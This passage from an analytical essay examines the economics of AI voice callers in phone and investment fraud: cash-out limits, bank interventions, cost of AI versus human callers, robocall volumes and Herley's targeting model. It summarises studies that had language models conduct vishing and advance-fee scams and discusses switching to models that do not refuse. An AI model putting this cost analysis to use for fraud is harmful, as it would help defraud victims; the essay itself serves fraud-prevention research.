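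The call centres in the Scam Empire files paid other people to move the money. *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money* (Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues, 2025) describes dozens of services that the centres called "payment service providers". Most had no licence and did not seem to match any registered company. They controlled bank accounts through shell companies with stand-in owners. A victim paid one of these companies, and the provider passed the money on through others or turned it into cryptocurrency.

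The providers charged 10% to 17%, compared with the 5% PayPal charges for international transfers. One provider that specialised in British accounts earned at least $650,000 in about eight months from a 13% commission, so it must have moved at least $5 million for the larger group. If all the Georgian group's staff earned a conversion agent's pay, its total wage bill would be about the same share of takings as these fees.

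If f is the share that goes on cash-out, the earlier formula for profit becomes:

operators' profit = N × (p × v × (1 − f) − c)

An AI caller can lower c, but f still applies to every additional dollar it brings in. If f is 13%, the operation keeps $87,000 of an extra $100,000 from victims, before its other costs.

Prices are a rough test of whether cash-out is the bottleneck. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley noted that stolen bank passwords sold very cheaply, and suggested that criminals were short of money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts, sometimes unwittingly. Mules turn a payment that a bank can trace and reverse into one that it can't, so another stolen password was worth little without enough of them.

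By the same reasoning, the leaked groups would not have paid about $1,000 for each new depositor if they had been unable to collect more money. They seem to have been at least as short of victims as of bank accounts. The comparison with 2010 is loose, though, because a thief with a stolen password makes a payment the customer never agreed to, while these victims sent the money themselves.

Other evidence from the leak suggests that cash-out is expensive but can be expanded. In one case, a centre obtained payment details for a £7,000 transfer within nine minutes. Providers often stopped operating, but new ones kept offering their services. When an Estonian firm that handled cryptocurrency payments closed in 2022, two Lithuanian firms replaced it. After the authorities fined one of those, a Polish company took over.

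Each channel was small compared with what the operation needed. Stocks and colleagues traced one network of at least 13 companies and 18 bank accounts that moved €4.9 million (about $5.4 million) from 600 people in just under two years. That is roughly $235,000 a month. The larger group took about $5.1 million in an average month, so it would have needed about 20 networks of this size. Both groups were large and had good contacts. Cash-out might well be a hard limit for a new operation with better callers but fewer contacts.

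Mules similarly have to move money before banks freeze it. In *Following the Fraud*, Westmore and Owen (2025) used Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left known mule accounts over eight weeks in 2024. Of the money that came in, nearly 28% left within 15 minutes and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. A bank that froze such an account an hour after the money arrived would save a little under half of it.

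Banks can improve on this by holding a suspicious payment before it leaves the victim's account, and UK banks now have extra time to do so. In Japan, police and nine banks agreed in May 2026 to share information faster so they can freeze accounts before the money moves on, as Adnkronos' *Japan Police Ink Pact with Banks to Swiftly Track Scam Proceeds* (2026) reports.

Westmore and Owen warn that mules may respond by moving money in other ways. Nearly a fifth of the money already left through debit card payments, and a tenth as cash. Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so some of the money probably never reached the people who ran the fraud. These figures come from one bank, which also funded the research. They cover only the mules it identified, and mules who move money more slowly may be harder to notice.

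It is also unclear whether mules are getting scarcer. Robertson writes in *Money mules as a service* that UK organisations reported more than 34,000 cases of suspected mule activity to the national fraud database in 2024, 8% fewer than the year before. The fall could mean that there were fewer mules or that banks caught fewer of them.

Some frauds also need someone to collect money in person. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) gives the roles of 334 people arrested in the first half of the year for "special fraud", a category that includes phone impersonation and online investment scams. Of these, 165 were couriers who collected cash or bank cards, 56 withdrew cash, and only 37 were callers.

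Couriers need not outnumber callers for this to be true, because a courier has to turn up at an agreed place, where the police may be waiting, while a caller can work from another country. Replacing callers with software would therefore remove only a small part of the risk of arrest for a gang like these. The compounds are different, because a raid there mostly catches callers.

### Payments stopped after the victim was persuaded

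Even after a caller has persuaded a victim to pay, the bank may stop the payment. Under the Banking Protocol, UK banks train branch staff to recognise customers who may be victims of fraud and to call the police. The scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). In one case staff stopped a couple from paying £15,000 to a roofing company that had cold-called them, but the couple had already paid it £16,000. The table compares prevented losses with losses from fraud that succeeded.

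| | Stopped | Lost or recorded | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK branch scheme, 2025, by value | £58.8 million | £576.4 million | 9% |
| Tokyo, first half of 2026, by value | ¥1.29 billion | ¥34.5 billion | 4% |
| Tokyo, first half of 2026, by cases | 898 | 3,100 | 22% |
| Hyogo, Japan, 2025, by cases | 2,156 | 1,967 | 52% |

The shares are not directly comparable. The figures for Hyogo, a prefecture that includes Kobe, come from Hyogo Prefectural Police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について* and count cases in which relatives and others spoke up in time. Hyogo stopped more cases than any other prefecture, so it is not typical. It also reports online investment and romance scams separately, while Tokyo's figures include them. Without those scams, Tokyo's share of cases would be at most 30%. The UK losses cover all "authorised" fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves, and many of those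 victims never visit a bank branch.

In Tokyo, the share stopped is much lower by value than by number of cases because people mostly stop small payments. The average stopped case involved ¥1.4 million and the average completed one ¥11.1 million. Convenience store workers stopped 343 cases, almost as many as the 353 that bank staff stopped, but the store cases averaged only about ¥97,000. 70% of the money lost went through online banking or cryptocurrency, where there is no clerk to notice the fraud.

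UK Finance also reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted "unauthorised" fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment. We can learn little about AI callers from that figure, because a victim they persuade to send money has authorised the payment.

Banks' checks on authorised payments seem to work better against impersonation than against investment fraud. UK losses to people posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since at least 2020, while losses to investment fraud reached a record £221.5 million. UK Finance explains that checking the payee's name and warning the customer can expose an impostor, but someone who believes in an investment is likely to ignore the warning. The early payments are also often small, so they do not look unusual. Some of the investment losses probably began in earlier years, because victims can take a long time to realise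 they have been defrauded.

Blocking a payment may also only delay the loss. Stocks and colleagues describe a woman whose callers told her to pay £25,000 to unlock money she had already sent. She tried to pay in instalments of £5,000, and her bank blocked all but the first. Over the following weeks she sent another £22,000 to different accounts. The callers received £27,000 in total, slightly more than they had asked for, but the case would appear as a success for the bank in a record of blocked payments.

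The uplift from an AI caller depends on whether cash-out removes a fixed share of payments or caps the total. Suppose victims agree to pay a human caller $100,000 and an AI caller $120,000. If banks stop 10% of payments in both cases, the operation receives $90,000 with the human caller and $108,000 with the AI, so the uplift is still 20%. If the operation can move only $90,000, it receives that amount with either caller and the uplift is zero.

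Checks by banks can stop some payments outright and shorten the life of the accounts that receive the rest. If an operation can obtain 26 accounts a month and each takes in $25,000 before a bank closes it, the operation can collect at most $650,000 a month, however persuasive its callers are.

Refunds move the loss from the victim to banks and payment firms without taking anything from the fraudsters. UK banks reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by new rules in their first year. The rules also leave out much of what the call centres in the leak did. In *Scam Empire*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Cavaglieri notes that UK protections do not cover money sent through cryptocurrency or foreign bank accounts.

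### Where a voice model could help with cash-out

Some of this work is conversation. Callers in the leaked recordings stayed in touch with victims while the victims paid and when a bank raised questions, and a voice model could do the same at any hour. The gain is probably modest where the obstacle is a branch clerk. If the UK branch scheme had stopped nothing in 2025, authorised fraud losses would have been about 10% higher. Tokyo's would have been about 4% higher without any of the recorded interventions. These figures exclude automated checks, so the gain there is less certain.

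A voice model could also pose as a customer and phone the bank directly. So far there is little sign of this in UK losses. Unauthorised fraud through telephone banking fell in 2025 to the lowest level UK Finance has ever reported.

Recruiting mules also takes persuasion, but Westmore and Owen quote the National Crime Agency as saying that criminals increasingly find mules online. A text model could help just as much there, so any uplift from a voice model would have to be help beyond what a text model provides.

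Other kinds of AI may do more than voice models to relieve a shortage of accounts. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to pass account-opening checks. If so, these tools could raise the limit on how much an operation can cash out, which would make AI callers more valuable. An estimate of what the voice model adds should include these tools in the baseline, because an operation could also use them with human callers.

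A voice model cannot collect cash from a victim or withdraw money from an ATM. Victims in Tokyo handed over ¥4.5 billion in cash and gold in the first half of 2026, 13% of all losses. A gang that relies on such payments needs more couriers to collect more of them.

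## Cost: what an AI caller saves compared with a human one

An operation short of leads or bank accounts can still gain from AI callers if they make the same calls for less money. In the economic model from the voice phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, a human caller at US wages loses $27 an hour. Three of the six AI voice models they tested also lose money, but the other three make $1 to $3 an hour.

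A fraudster would first have to build the calling system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours of work, or $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's average pay of $62 an hour. Earning that back would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calling, depending on the voice model.

### Rebuilding the arithmetic

The payback times give more exact hourly profits. The three profitable models take 226, 282 and 655 days to break even, which implies profits of $2.97, $2.38 and $1.03 an hour if each makes one call at a time, day and night.

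The same research group had already estimated the profits of phishing emails. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, uses a formula that looks like this in the notation from earlier, with t for the hours a person spends on each email and w for the hourly wage:

profit per hour = (p × v − c) / t − w

Here c covers only software and similar costs. In the experiment, 54% of people clicked a link in an email written by a human expert. The study assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136, so each email brings in about $1.73. An expert who spends half an hour on each email makes less than $3.50 an hour, about $31 below the average US wage of $34.55. AI-written emails did equally well and took one minute of human time each, so they make $66 an hour after subtracting the same wage.

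The wage in this formula is what the fraudster could earn in an ordinary job. A loss of $27 an hour means an American would be $27 an hour better off doing average work than making scam calls. If the voice study uses the same wage as the email study, its human callers take in about $7.55 an hour.

The email study's other inputs could produce a figure like that. In the voice study, 16.5% of people said they would or might comply with an AI caller. If 2.35% of those people went on to pay $136, the average call would bring in 53 cents. A caller would then take in $7.55 an hour by making about 14 calls, or one roughly every four minutes.

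These inputs are rough. The 2.35% is a conversion rate from legitimate online marketing, and the email study also tests rates from 0.6% to 7.9%. AI emails lose $11 an hour at the lowest rate and make $310 an hour at the highest. The $136 is an industry estimate for phishing in general, while the median loss that Americans report from phone fraud is $1,835. If each success brought in $1,835 and nothing else changed, human callers would take in about $102 an hour and be clearly profitable even at US wages. People probably report large losses more often than small ones, so $1,835 may be too high. Still, whether human callers lose money at US wages depends heavily on how much each success brings in.

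The voice models' profits are also fragile, because they depend on what people said in a survey after hearing a recording or reading a transcript. Assuming an AI caller also takes in $7.55 an hour, the best model would make no profit if real victims paid 39% less than the survey implies. The weakest of the three profitable models would make none if they paid 14% less.

The difference in profit between human and AI callers can be estimated more reliably than either profit. If the two are equally convincing, an error in the value of a successful call changes both profits by the same amount and doesn't affect the difference, which is the human caller's wage minus the cost of running the AI.

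### The wage at which human and AI callers break even

A human caller who takes in $7.55 an hour is as profitable as the best voice model at a wage of $4.58 an hour. For the other two profitable models, the break-even wages are $5.17 and $6.52. Because the $27 loss is rounded, each of these wages could be off by about 50 cents.

The table applies this to callers in different places. The Georgian row uses the conversion desk's pay, given earlier. For India, the table assumes that callers earn only a commission of 5% to 10%. Nobody has published reliable costs for coerced workers, so that row uses invented figures: $500 a month for food, housing and guards, $170 for the expected cost of raids, and 300 hours of work.

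| Caller | Cost per hour | Profit per hour | Change in profit if the best AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, average wage | $34.55 | −$27.00 | +$29.97 |
| Georgia, conversion desk | $8 to $10 | −$2.45 to −$0.45 | +$3.42 to +$5.42 |
| Coerced worker (invented figures) | $2.23 | $5.32 | −$2.35 |
| Philippines, $2 an hour | $2.00 | $5.55 | −$2.58 |
| India, on commission | $0.38 to $0.76 | $6.79 to $7.17 | −$4.20 to −$3.82 |

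An AI caller saves a lot of money compared with an American caller, a modest amount compared with a Georgian one, and nothing compared with the rest. Heiding similarly wrote in an online comment that a Philippine worker paid about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the voice models, but expects this to change in the coming years.

In Heiding's email study, AI makes $98 an hour compared with $1.20 for human experts, even at the world's average wage of $2.25 an hour. The AI does in one minute what takes an expert thirty. An AI caller can't speed up a phone call like that because it has to talk and listen at the victim's pace.

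The Georgian row shows a loss, although the Tbilisi call centre whose records leaked was very profitable. It took in about $12,000 per employee per month, or $69 an hour, which is nine times the takings in the model. The last column is still a reasonable guide to the centre's savings, because they depend on pay and the price of the AI, not on how much victims lose. Saving $3.42 to $5.42 an hour would be worth 5% to 8% of what the average employee brought in.

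When human callers work on commission, the saving depends on how much they take from victims. An AI that costs $4.80 an hour would be cheaper than an Indian caller earning a 10% commission only if the caller took more than $48 an hour.

### Prices per minute

Figures from before the voice study show how costs have changed. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI caller named ViKing as a cascade of separate programs. ViKing phoned 240 paid participants, each playing a secretary at an invented company, and tried to get confidential details such as a password. The average call lasted 109 seconds and cost $0.39, or about 21 cents a minute and $12.70 an hour.

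The synthetic voice made up 72% of the cost of a call, so by the cost-share rule above, free speech synthesis would have reduced that cost to 11 cents. The language model that decided what to say cost less than 7 cents.

ViKing succeeded with 77% of participants who had no warning about such calls and 33% of those who had the strongest warning. Dividing the cost of a call by these rates gives $0.50 to $1.16 per success. That is cheap, but the participants were playing a role and the secrets they gave away were made up. No human callers attempted the same task, so the study doesn't measure how much an AI caller saves.

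By 2025, commercial services cost roughly 30% to 60% less than that per hour. *The economics of replacing call center workers with AIs* compared two commercial services, at $5.40 and about $9 an hour, with call centre wages in the countries where US companies send this work. The cheaper service could compete with South African staff, but people still cost less in most developing countries. A start-up that replaced Canadian receptionists on $12 an hour would barely break even after its other expenses.

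More recent prices are less certain because the available ones are undated and come mostly from companies that sell the technology. Telnyx's *Conversational AI* uses 8 cents a minute in a worked example. Open University's *Cost Comparison of AI Receptionist vs. Human Receptionists and BPO Services* gives about $8 for an hour of conversation. Retell AI's *The ROI of AI Voice Agents* puts a system with every optional extra at under 25 cents a minute. These prices range from about $4.80 to $15 an hour, and the break-even wages of $4.58 to $6.52 are near the low end. This comparison is a useful check because the break-even wage should equal the price of the AI if it is as convincing as a person.

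These are prices for an hour of conversation, however, and a human caller also costs money between conversations. The Open University's example has a receptionist who earns $20 an hour but is on the phone for only 20 minutes of it. An AI would cost $2.67 for those 20 minutes. The break-even wage is therefore the AI's hourly price multiplied by the share of the shift that a person spends talking:

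| Share of shift spent talking | Break-even wage, AI at $4.80 an hour | Break-even wage, AI at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.80 | $15.00 |
| 50% | $2.40 | $7.50 |
| 33% | $1.60 | $5.00 |

Counting the time callers are paid but not talking could reverse the result for the cheapest workers. A caller on $2 an hour who talks for a third of the time costs $6 per hour of conversation, more than the cheapest AI. The recordings from Tbilisi come to about seven hours per employee per month, or 4% of working time. Even if nine-tenths of the recordings are missing, the staff talked for only 40% of their shifts.

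The prices that legitimate businesses pay also suggest that idle time and overheads are large. Sacra's *Retell AI at $60M/year up 650% YoY* gives $0.30 to $0.80 a minute for offshore human agents, or $18 to $48 an hour, which is many times what most of them earn. Part of the difference is the outsourcing company's profit, which a fraud operation with its own callers would not pay. Still, the wage at which AI callers become worthwhile is probably lower than the model's $4.58, and could be below $2 for an operation whose staff spend most of their time waiting for someone to answer.

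The 2025 comparison projected that AI would match the cheapest human labour around 2030, assuming that the cost of running models falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the price would fall from $5.40 in 2025 to below $2 by 2028, but it would not reach 76 cents, the most that an Indian caller on a 10% commission costs in the model, until about 2031. The price could fall faster. One reader of the comparison noted that a service's fee seemed far higher than its computing cost, and competition tends to remove such margins.

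### Development cost is a weak barrier

A payback time of 226 to 655 days assumes that the system makes one call at a time. Software can make many at once, and the payback time shrinks in proportion:

days to recover the cost = $16,120 / (24 × profit per hour × simultaneous calls)

A system that makes 10 calls at once pays for itself in 23 to 66 days, and one that makes 100 does so in two to seven. Few people answer the phone at night, so an operation might make calls only eight hours a day, which would triple these times. The system that makes 100 calls at once would still pay for itself within three weeks.

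The hours on the phone stay the same, at 5,400 to 15,700, or 76,000 to 220,000 calls at 14 calls an hour. A small operation may not have enough leads for this many calls, and extra phone lines would not help. The Tbilisi group's recordings total just over 20,000 hours in nearly three years, so at that pace the group would have needed nine months to more than two years to spend this many hours on the phone.

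But a group of that size took in about $1 million a month, so it could afford $16,120, roughly half a day's takings. Smaller operations could share the cost by buying from the same developer, much as they already share marketers and payment firms.

The true cost of development is probably lower. The email study gives the same 260 hours, its researchers' estimate of the time they spent on an email tool at five hours a week for a year, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a voice system takes to build. According to the Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, linking separate speech and language tools to a phone line used to be difficult, but with newer speech models someone can build such a system in minutes. If the work took 26 hours instead of 260, the best model would recover the cost in 23 days with a single line.

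Simultaneous calls could also make the fraud profitable enough to attract someone in a rich country. One person running 12 lines that each earn $2.97 an hour could make slightly more than the average US wage. With the weakest language model that is still profitable, they would need 34 lines. Both estimates assume that the person can find enough people to call and that the lines need little attention.

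### Is trafficked labour still cheaper?

In late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model for text conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said staff used ChatGPT in their daily work. Staff used it to translate, adjust their tone and draft replies, then copied the text by hand. Compounds therefore found AI worth using alongside workers before they found it cheap enough to replace them.

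For text, the comparison has probably reversed since then. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current language models carry out a simple advance-fee fraud, in which a seller offers free furniture and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. Each model also played the buyers. Counting both sides, the 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or 1.5 cents per conversation.

By comparison, the coerced worker in the table costs $670 a month, or about $22 per conversation if the worker keeps 30 going. Squire's conversations usually ended within a few messages, while romance-baiting takes weeks, and a model's costs can grow faster than the length of the chat because it has to reprocess earlier messages. But even if a month of chat cost 500 times as much as one of Squire's conversations, it would come to $7.50.

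Voice is much more expensive, at $4.80 to $15 an hour, so $22 buys about 1.5 to 4.6 hours of calls. That might be enough for an occasional call to a victim who mostly communicates by text, but not for daily conversations. A coerced worker who spent most of a shift on the phone would cost less than any AI caller, except possibly the lowest-priced ones.

A compound may also save less than $670 a month for each existing worker it replaces. It has already paid for the building and needs guards as long as anyone is there, so replacing a tenth of the workers would save less than a tenth of the upkeep. This could help explain why insiders considered people cheaper. The saving would be larger for a syndicate deciding whether to open a new compound, or one that had just lost a compound in a raid.

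### Refusals, closed accounts and supervision

Heiding and colleagues' model does not seem to allow for AI callers that refuse. In Squire's test, one model refused all 120 times, and another often stopped to warn the buyer. A third usually agreed to accept payment on delivery, which defeats the fraud. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Squire used language models as the buyers and designed them to be persuadable, so this figure measures how often the sellers went through with the fraud, not how many people would pay.

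Refusals had little effect on computing costs. The seller's side cost from under half a cent to 13 cents per payment, depending on the model, compared with a delivery fee of $70 or an initial $35. The most expensive model collected a payment in only 25 of 120 conversations. A fraudster could avoid that cost by switching to a more willing model, and the four cheapest were all willing.

A refusal in the middle of a phone call could be much more expensive, because it may lose the victim. In the larger of the leaked operations, a lead cost about $70 and brought in $640 on average. Suppose a conversion agent on $9 an hour spends three hours of paid time on each lead, and an AI caller could do the same work for $7. The operation would save $20 per lead. But if the AI refused, misheard or aroused suspicion often enough to reduce takings by more than about 3%, the operation would lose more than it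 saved.

Companies that provide models and phone lines can also close the accounts of customers they suspect of fraud. Squire did not test this, but notes that a real scam needs an account that survives moderation. Heiding's email study includes a similar cost, about one cent per email, for replacing web domains that spam filters block. Account closures add an hourly cost equal to the cost of replacing an account divided by the hours of calls it lasts. If a replacement costs $200 in fees and labour, that adds $2 an hour when the account lasts for 100 hours of calls, but only 20 cents when it lasts for 1,000. Providers that detect fraud quickly can therefore make an AI caller considerably more expensive, even if the fraudster always finds another account.

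Someone also has to check that the calls are going well. Retell AI charges 10 cents a minute for automated review of every call. That is $6 per hour of calls, about twice the hourly earnings that Heiding and colleagues model for the best voice model. A human supervisor may be cheaper, since a manager on the reported Georgian salary of $3,600 a month costs about $21 an hour, or roughly $1 an hour per line when watching 20 lines.

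Adding $1 an hour for supervision and $2 an hour for closed accounts would eliminate the best model's profit of $2.97 an hour. The same $3 would be about 4% of revenue for an operation that takes in $69 an hour.

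## Scale: what more calls bring in

Cheaper calls let an operation place more of them, but its revenue will usually grow more slowly than the number of calls. Many calls go unanswered. Some answered calls never become conversations, and many conversations are with someone whom the operation or a rival has already called. It therefore helps to keep separate counts of calls placed, calls answered, conversations held and new people reached.

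Placing calls has been nearly free for years, because software does the dialling and phone companies don't charge for unanswered calls. AI callers automate the conversation too, so a fraud operation can talk to everyone who picks up without hiring more staff.

The June 2026 study *Robocalls* shows how far these counts can diverge. Researchers at Infobip, a communications company, set up a "honeypot" of more than 100,000 phone numbers that they neither advertised nor used, and logged who called between June 2025 and February 2026. The roughly 102,000 numbers outside the US received 432,538 calls, not counting callers who rang only once. These calls went to only 9,656 numbers, an average of 45 each, while more than 90% of the numbers received none of them.

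About three-quarters of the US calls the honeypot recorded, and 59% of the others, contained no speech. The researchers suspect that some callers only want to find out which numbers work, and that others play their message only if software detects a human. The honeypot also announced that it was recording, which may have put some callers off.

### Few people answer, and repeated calls reach fewer new people

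Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) found that 19% of Americans generally picked up such calls. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* reports a more recent survey of over 12,000 people in six countries, in which 14% said they answer unknown numbers immediately, 28% said they reject the call, and 41% said they wait to see if the caller leaves a voicemail. Hiya sells call protection, and the two surveys differ in their questions and countries, so the apparent fall may not be real. If it is, a fraud operation now has to place 36% more calls to get the same number of answers.

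An operation can call the same list again, but more and more of the people who answer will be ones it has already talked to. The table assumes that everyone on a list has a 14% chance of answering each call.

| Calls to each person | Share of the list reached at least once | Increase in people reached from doubling the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | |
| 2 | 26% | 86% |
| 4 | 45% | 74% |
| 8 | 70% | 55% |
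| 16 | 91% | 30% |
| 32 | 99% | 9% |

This probably overstates how many people the caller would reach. Information Security Buzz describes a survey in which more than a quarter of Americans said they never answer unknown numbers. In the extreme case where 14% of people always answer and everyone else never does, calling again after the first round reaches no one new.

Operations that buy leads have an advantage, since the people they call left their number and may expect a call. But making more calls won't produce more leads. The Georgian group in the Scam Empire files recorded about 160 calls for each person who paid, so its staff were presumably already calling the same people many times.

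Calls from rival operations also make people less willing to answer. Americans in Hiya's survey reported an average of 10 unwanted calls a week, according to Telecompetitor, while those in the other survey reported 16 spam calls a month. If one operation doubled its calls, the public would hardly notice, but if every operation did and the share of calls people answer fell by a third, each would get only 33% more answers. An estimate based on one early adopter of AI callers would therefore overstate the effect of every operation adopting them.

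### What happened when dialling became cheap

Robocalls automated dialling and the opening message long before language models could talk. Americans have received about 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year for five years, according to estimates from the call-protection company YouMail reported by Telecompetitor. The number should have kept growing if the price of a call had been the main limit on telephone fraud. In July 2026 Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls, of which 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Many of the others were reminders and notifications.

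These estimates are uncertain because YouMail extrapolates from calls to its own users (Enterprise Security Tech, 2026). *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) reports that calls to a US honeypot fell by 25% to 50% over five years, but *Robocalls* cites a 15.6% rise in scam and telemarketing calls in 2025. Robocallers may have learned to avoid the honeypot, which would explain part of the decline there. When Infobip's honeypot switched from rejecting calls to answering them with a warning, calls dropped, sometimes to a tenth of their previous number. Still, none of these sources shows the sustained growth one might expect from nearly free calls.

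The average call also brings in very little. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, which is 3.6 cents for each of roughly 31 billion scam and telemarketing robocalls. If people answered 14% of those calls, that is about 26 cents per answered call, which would pay for around three minutes of the cheapest AI conversation. The true figure could be much higher, because many victims don't report their losses and many of the calls are ordinary telemarketing, or lower, because some of the losses came from calls that scammers dialled by hand.

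Losses can change without much change in the number of calls. The median reported loss to phone fraud rose by 31% between 2022 and 2025, from $1,400 to $1,835, while YouMail's annual call totals barely changed.

Robocalls are an imperfect precedent for AI callers because a recording can't answer questions. It usually asks the person to press a key or call back, and a human often takes over from there. About a third of the US robocalls that Infobip transcribed gave a number to call. The number of robocalls may have levelled off because the public stopped answering, which would limit AI callers too, or because robocall operations had too few people to talk to those who responded, a limit that AI callers would remove. The call counts are consistent with both explanations.

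### Authentication, blocking and the supply of numbers

Phone companies and regulators have tried to make bulk calling harder by checking the number a caller displays. The US system, STIR/SHAKEN, has been required for most phone companies since June 2021. The company where a call begins signs it digitally. With the strongest kind of signature, level A, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer is entitled to use the number, but not that the call is honest.

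Robocallers have adapted to call signing. Prasad and colleagues found that the share of unsolicited calls with a signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024, and about half of the calls in 2024 had level A. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 42% of all calls had a signature that month. The samples differ, but there is no sign that signatures are rarer on robocalls.

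Calls also lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for phone networks, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with only 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, has more recently focused on the supply of phone numbers. In December 2025 it tightened its rules because robocallers were avoiding the checks by using internet phone providers with access to numbers (FCC, 2025). The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes raising the standards for signatures and cutting off providers that enable illegal calls. In November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). It is too early to measure the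 effect of these changes.

Blocking known numbers has limited value because callers change them often. Prasad and colleagues estimated that a list of numbers that had already called a honeypot could stop at most 43% to 55% of later calls to that honeypot. Lists from other sources would have stopped at most 10% to 21%. A filter that stops half of all calls would not halve fraudsters' income if software let them dial twice as many.

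Acting against the phone companies that carry the calls seems to work better, but it is slow. Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the campaigns that US regulators targeted in one project stopped. But those campaigns made only 5.5% of the calls in the study, and the honeypot had recorded them an average of 387 days before investigators did. The most resilient campaign spread its calls over 10 phone companies.

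*Robocalls* reports that since November 2025 Italian operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day that come from abroad but display Italian numbers. This should make foreign callers less convincing, because people tend to trust local numbers. Of the calls to Infobip's honeypot, 90% displayed a number from the same country as the phone they rang. But a foreign number doesn't always put people off. In Japan, international calls made up about 80% of fraud calls in the first half of 2025, while losses to phone and social media fraud were 2.6 times as high as a year earlier.

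These measures affect human and AI callers alike, but they matter more to an operation that wants to grow by placing more calls. Suppose a phone number costs $2. If the operation can make 200 calls before phones start to label the number as spam, the number adds one cent to the cost of each call. If the operation can make only 10, the number adds 20 cents.

### Herley's argument about whom to pursue

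Even when the first contact is free, someone has to deal with the people who respond. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why so many scam emails tell an absurd story about a West African fortune. Each reply begins a long exchange, and anyone who backs out before paying has wasted the fraudster's time. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more victims, but the fraudster would earn less because of the time spent on people who never pay.

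The earlier rule that a call is worth making when p × v exceeds c applies here too, with c as the cost of pursuing one person. Dividing by the payment, v, gives a threshold for p, the chance that the person pays:

p > c / v

Herley writes the threshold as C / (G + C), where G is the gain after subtracting the cost C. G + C is the full payment, so the two rules are the same.

If a victim pays $1,000 and pursuing each person costs $5, the fraudster profits on average from pursuing anyone with more than a 0.5% chance of paying. If the cost falls to $0.40, the threshold falls to 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The cost could plausibly fall this far if the AI replaces someone on a US wage. Replacing a Georgian agent who spends the whole shift talking would only halve it.

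How many more people the fraudster then pursues depends on how well they can predict who will pay. In Herley's main example, a fraudster given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't can pick the one who would 90% of the time. The table applies the rule to this fraudster and a population of one million, in which 1,000 people (an invented figure) would pay $1,000 each if pursued.

| Cost per person pursued | Threshold | People pursued | People who pay | Takings | Profit |
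|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5% | 37,000 | 506 | $506,000 | $323,000 |
| $2.50 | 0.25% | 79,000 | 655 | $655,000 | $457,000 |
| $0.40 | 0.04% | 345,000 | 921 | $921,000 | $783,000 |

When the cost falls from $5 to $0.40, the fraudster pursues more than nine times as many people but takes only 1.8 times as much money. When the cost halves, the fraudster pursues about twice as many people and takes 29% more money.

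The model therefore predicts that AI callers would spend time on people whom fraudsters now drop as too sceptical or too poor, and that opening pitches would become more believable because fraudsters would have less need to repel anyone. That could make fraud harder to recognise, and far more people who never pay would have to deal with it.

### Where the model fails

Herley's evidence is mostly the wording of emails in an online collection, 51% of which mentioned Nigeria. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that there are no data on which emails succeed. Newcomers with little money might be copying a familiar format, and most might fail. This is a reasonable objection to Herley's explanation of the emails, but it doesn't affect the threshold, which is just arithmetic.

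The model also fits some phone frauds poorly. A caller who poses as a bank wants to be believed from the start, and the call may be so short that screening people out would save little time.

For the investment frauds in the leaked files, the threshold was probably already too low to rule out many leads. The larger group took about $9,100 from the average person who paid. Even if each lead took $27 of an agent's time, a 0.3% chance of a first deposit would have been enough to cover that cost, and 7% of leads made one. Cheaper calls would save such a group money but wouldn't much change whom it calls.

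A fraudster also has to learn by trial and error who is likely to pay, while rivals may be pursuing the same people. Herley points out that this is risky for anyone with a small budget. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At $0.40 per attempt, the same budget would cover 25,000 attempts, and the fraudster would be very unlikely to run out before succeeding. Cheap conversations might therefore help newcomers more than the threshold suggests, although newcomers would still need a way to collect victims' money.

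### New languages

Calling in a new language gives the operation a list of people it hasn't called before. In the earlier table, going from 8 to 16 calls per person reaches another 21% of the original list. Making those extra calls to an equally long list in another country would reach 70% of it, more than three times as many new people.

Other countries seem to receive far fewer calls than the US. US numbers in Infobip's honeypot received about 690 calls each on average, compared with about four for numbers elsewhere. Language is probably part of the reason. Half of the calls outside the US went to British numbers, and 59% of the recordings with enough speech to analyse were in English. Spanish made up 14%, Polish 8%, Hindi 7% and Czech less than 2%. But these shares also depend on where Infobip had numbers. Prasad and colleagues also attribute the high US call volume to deregulation, which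 left the country with more than 1,000 phone companies and made robocalling easy.

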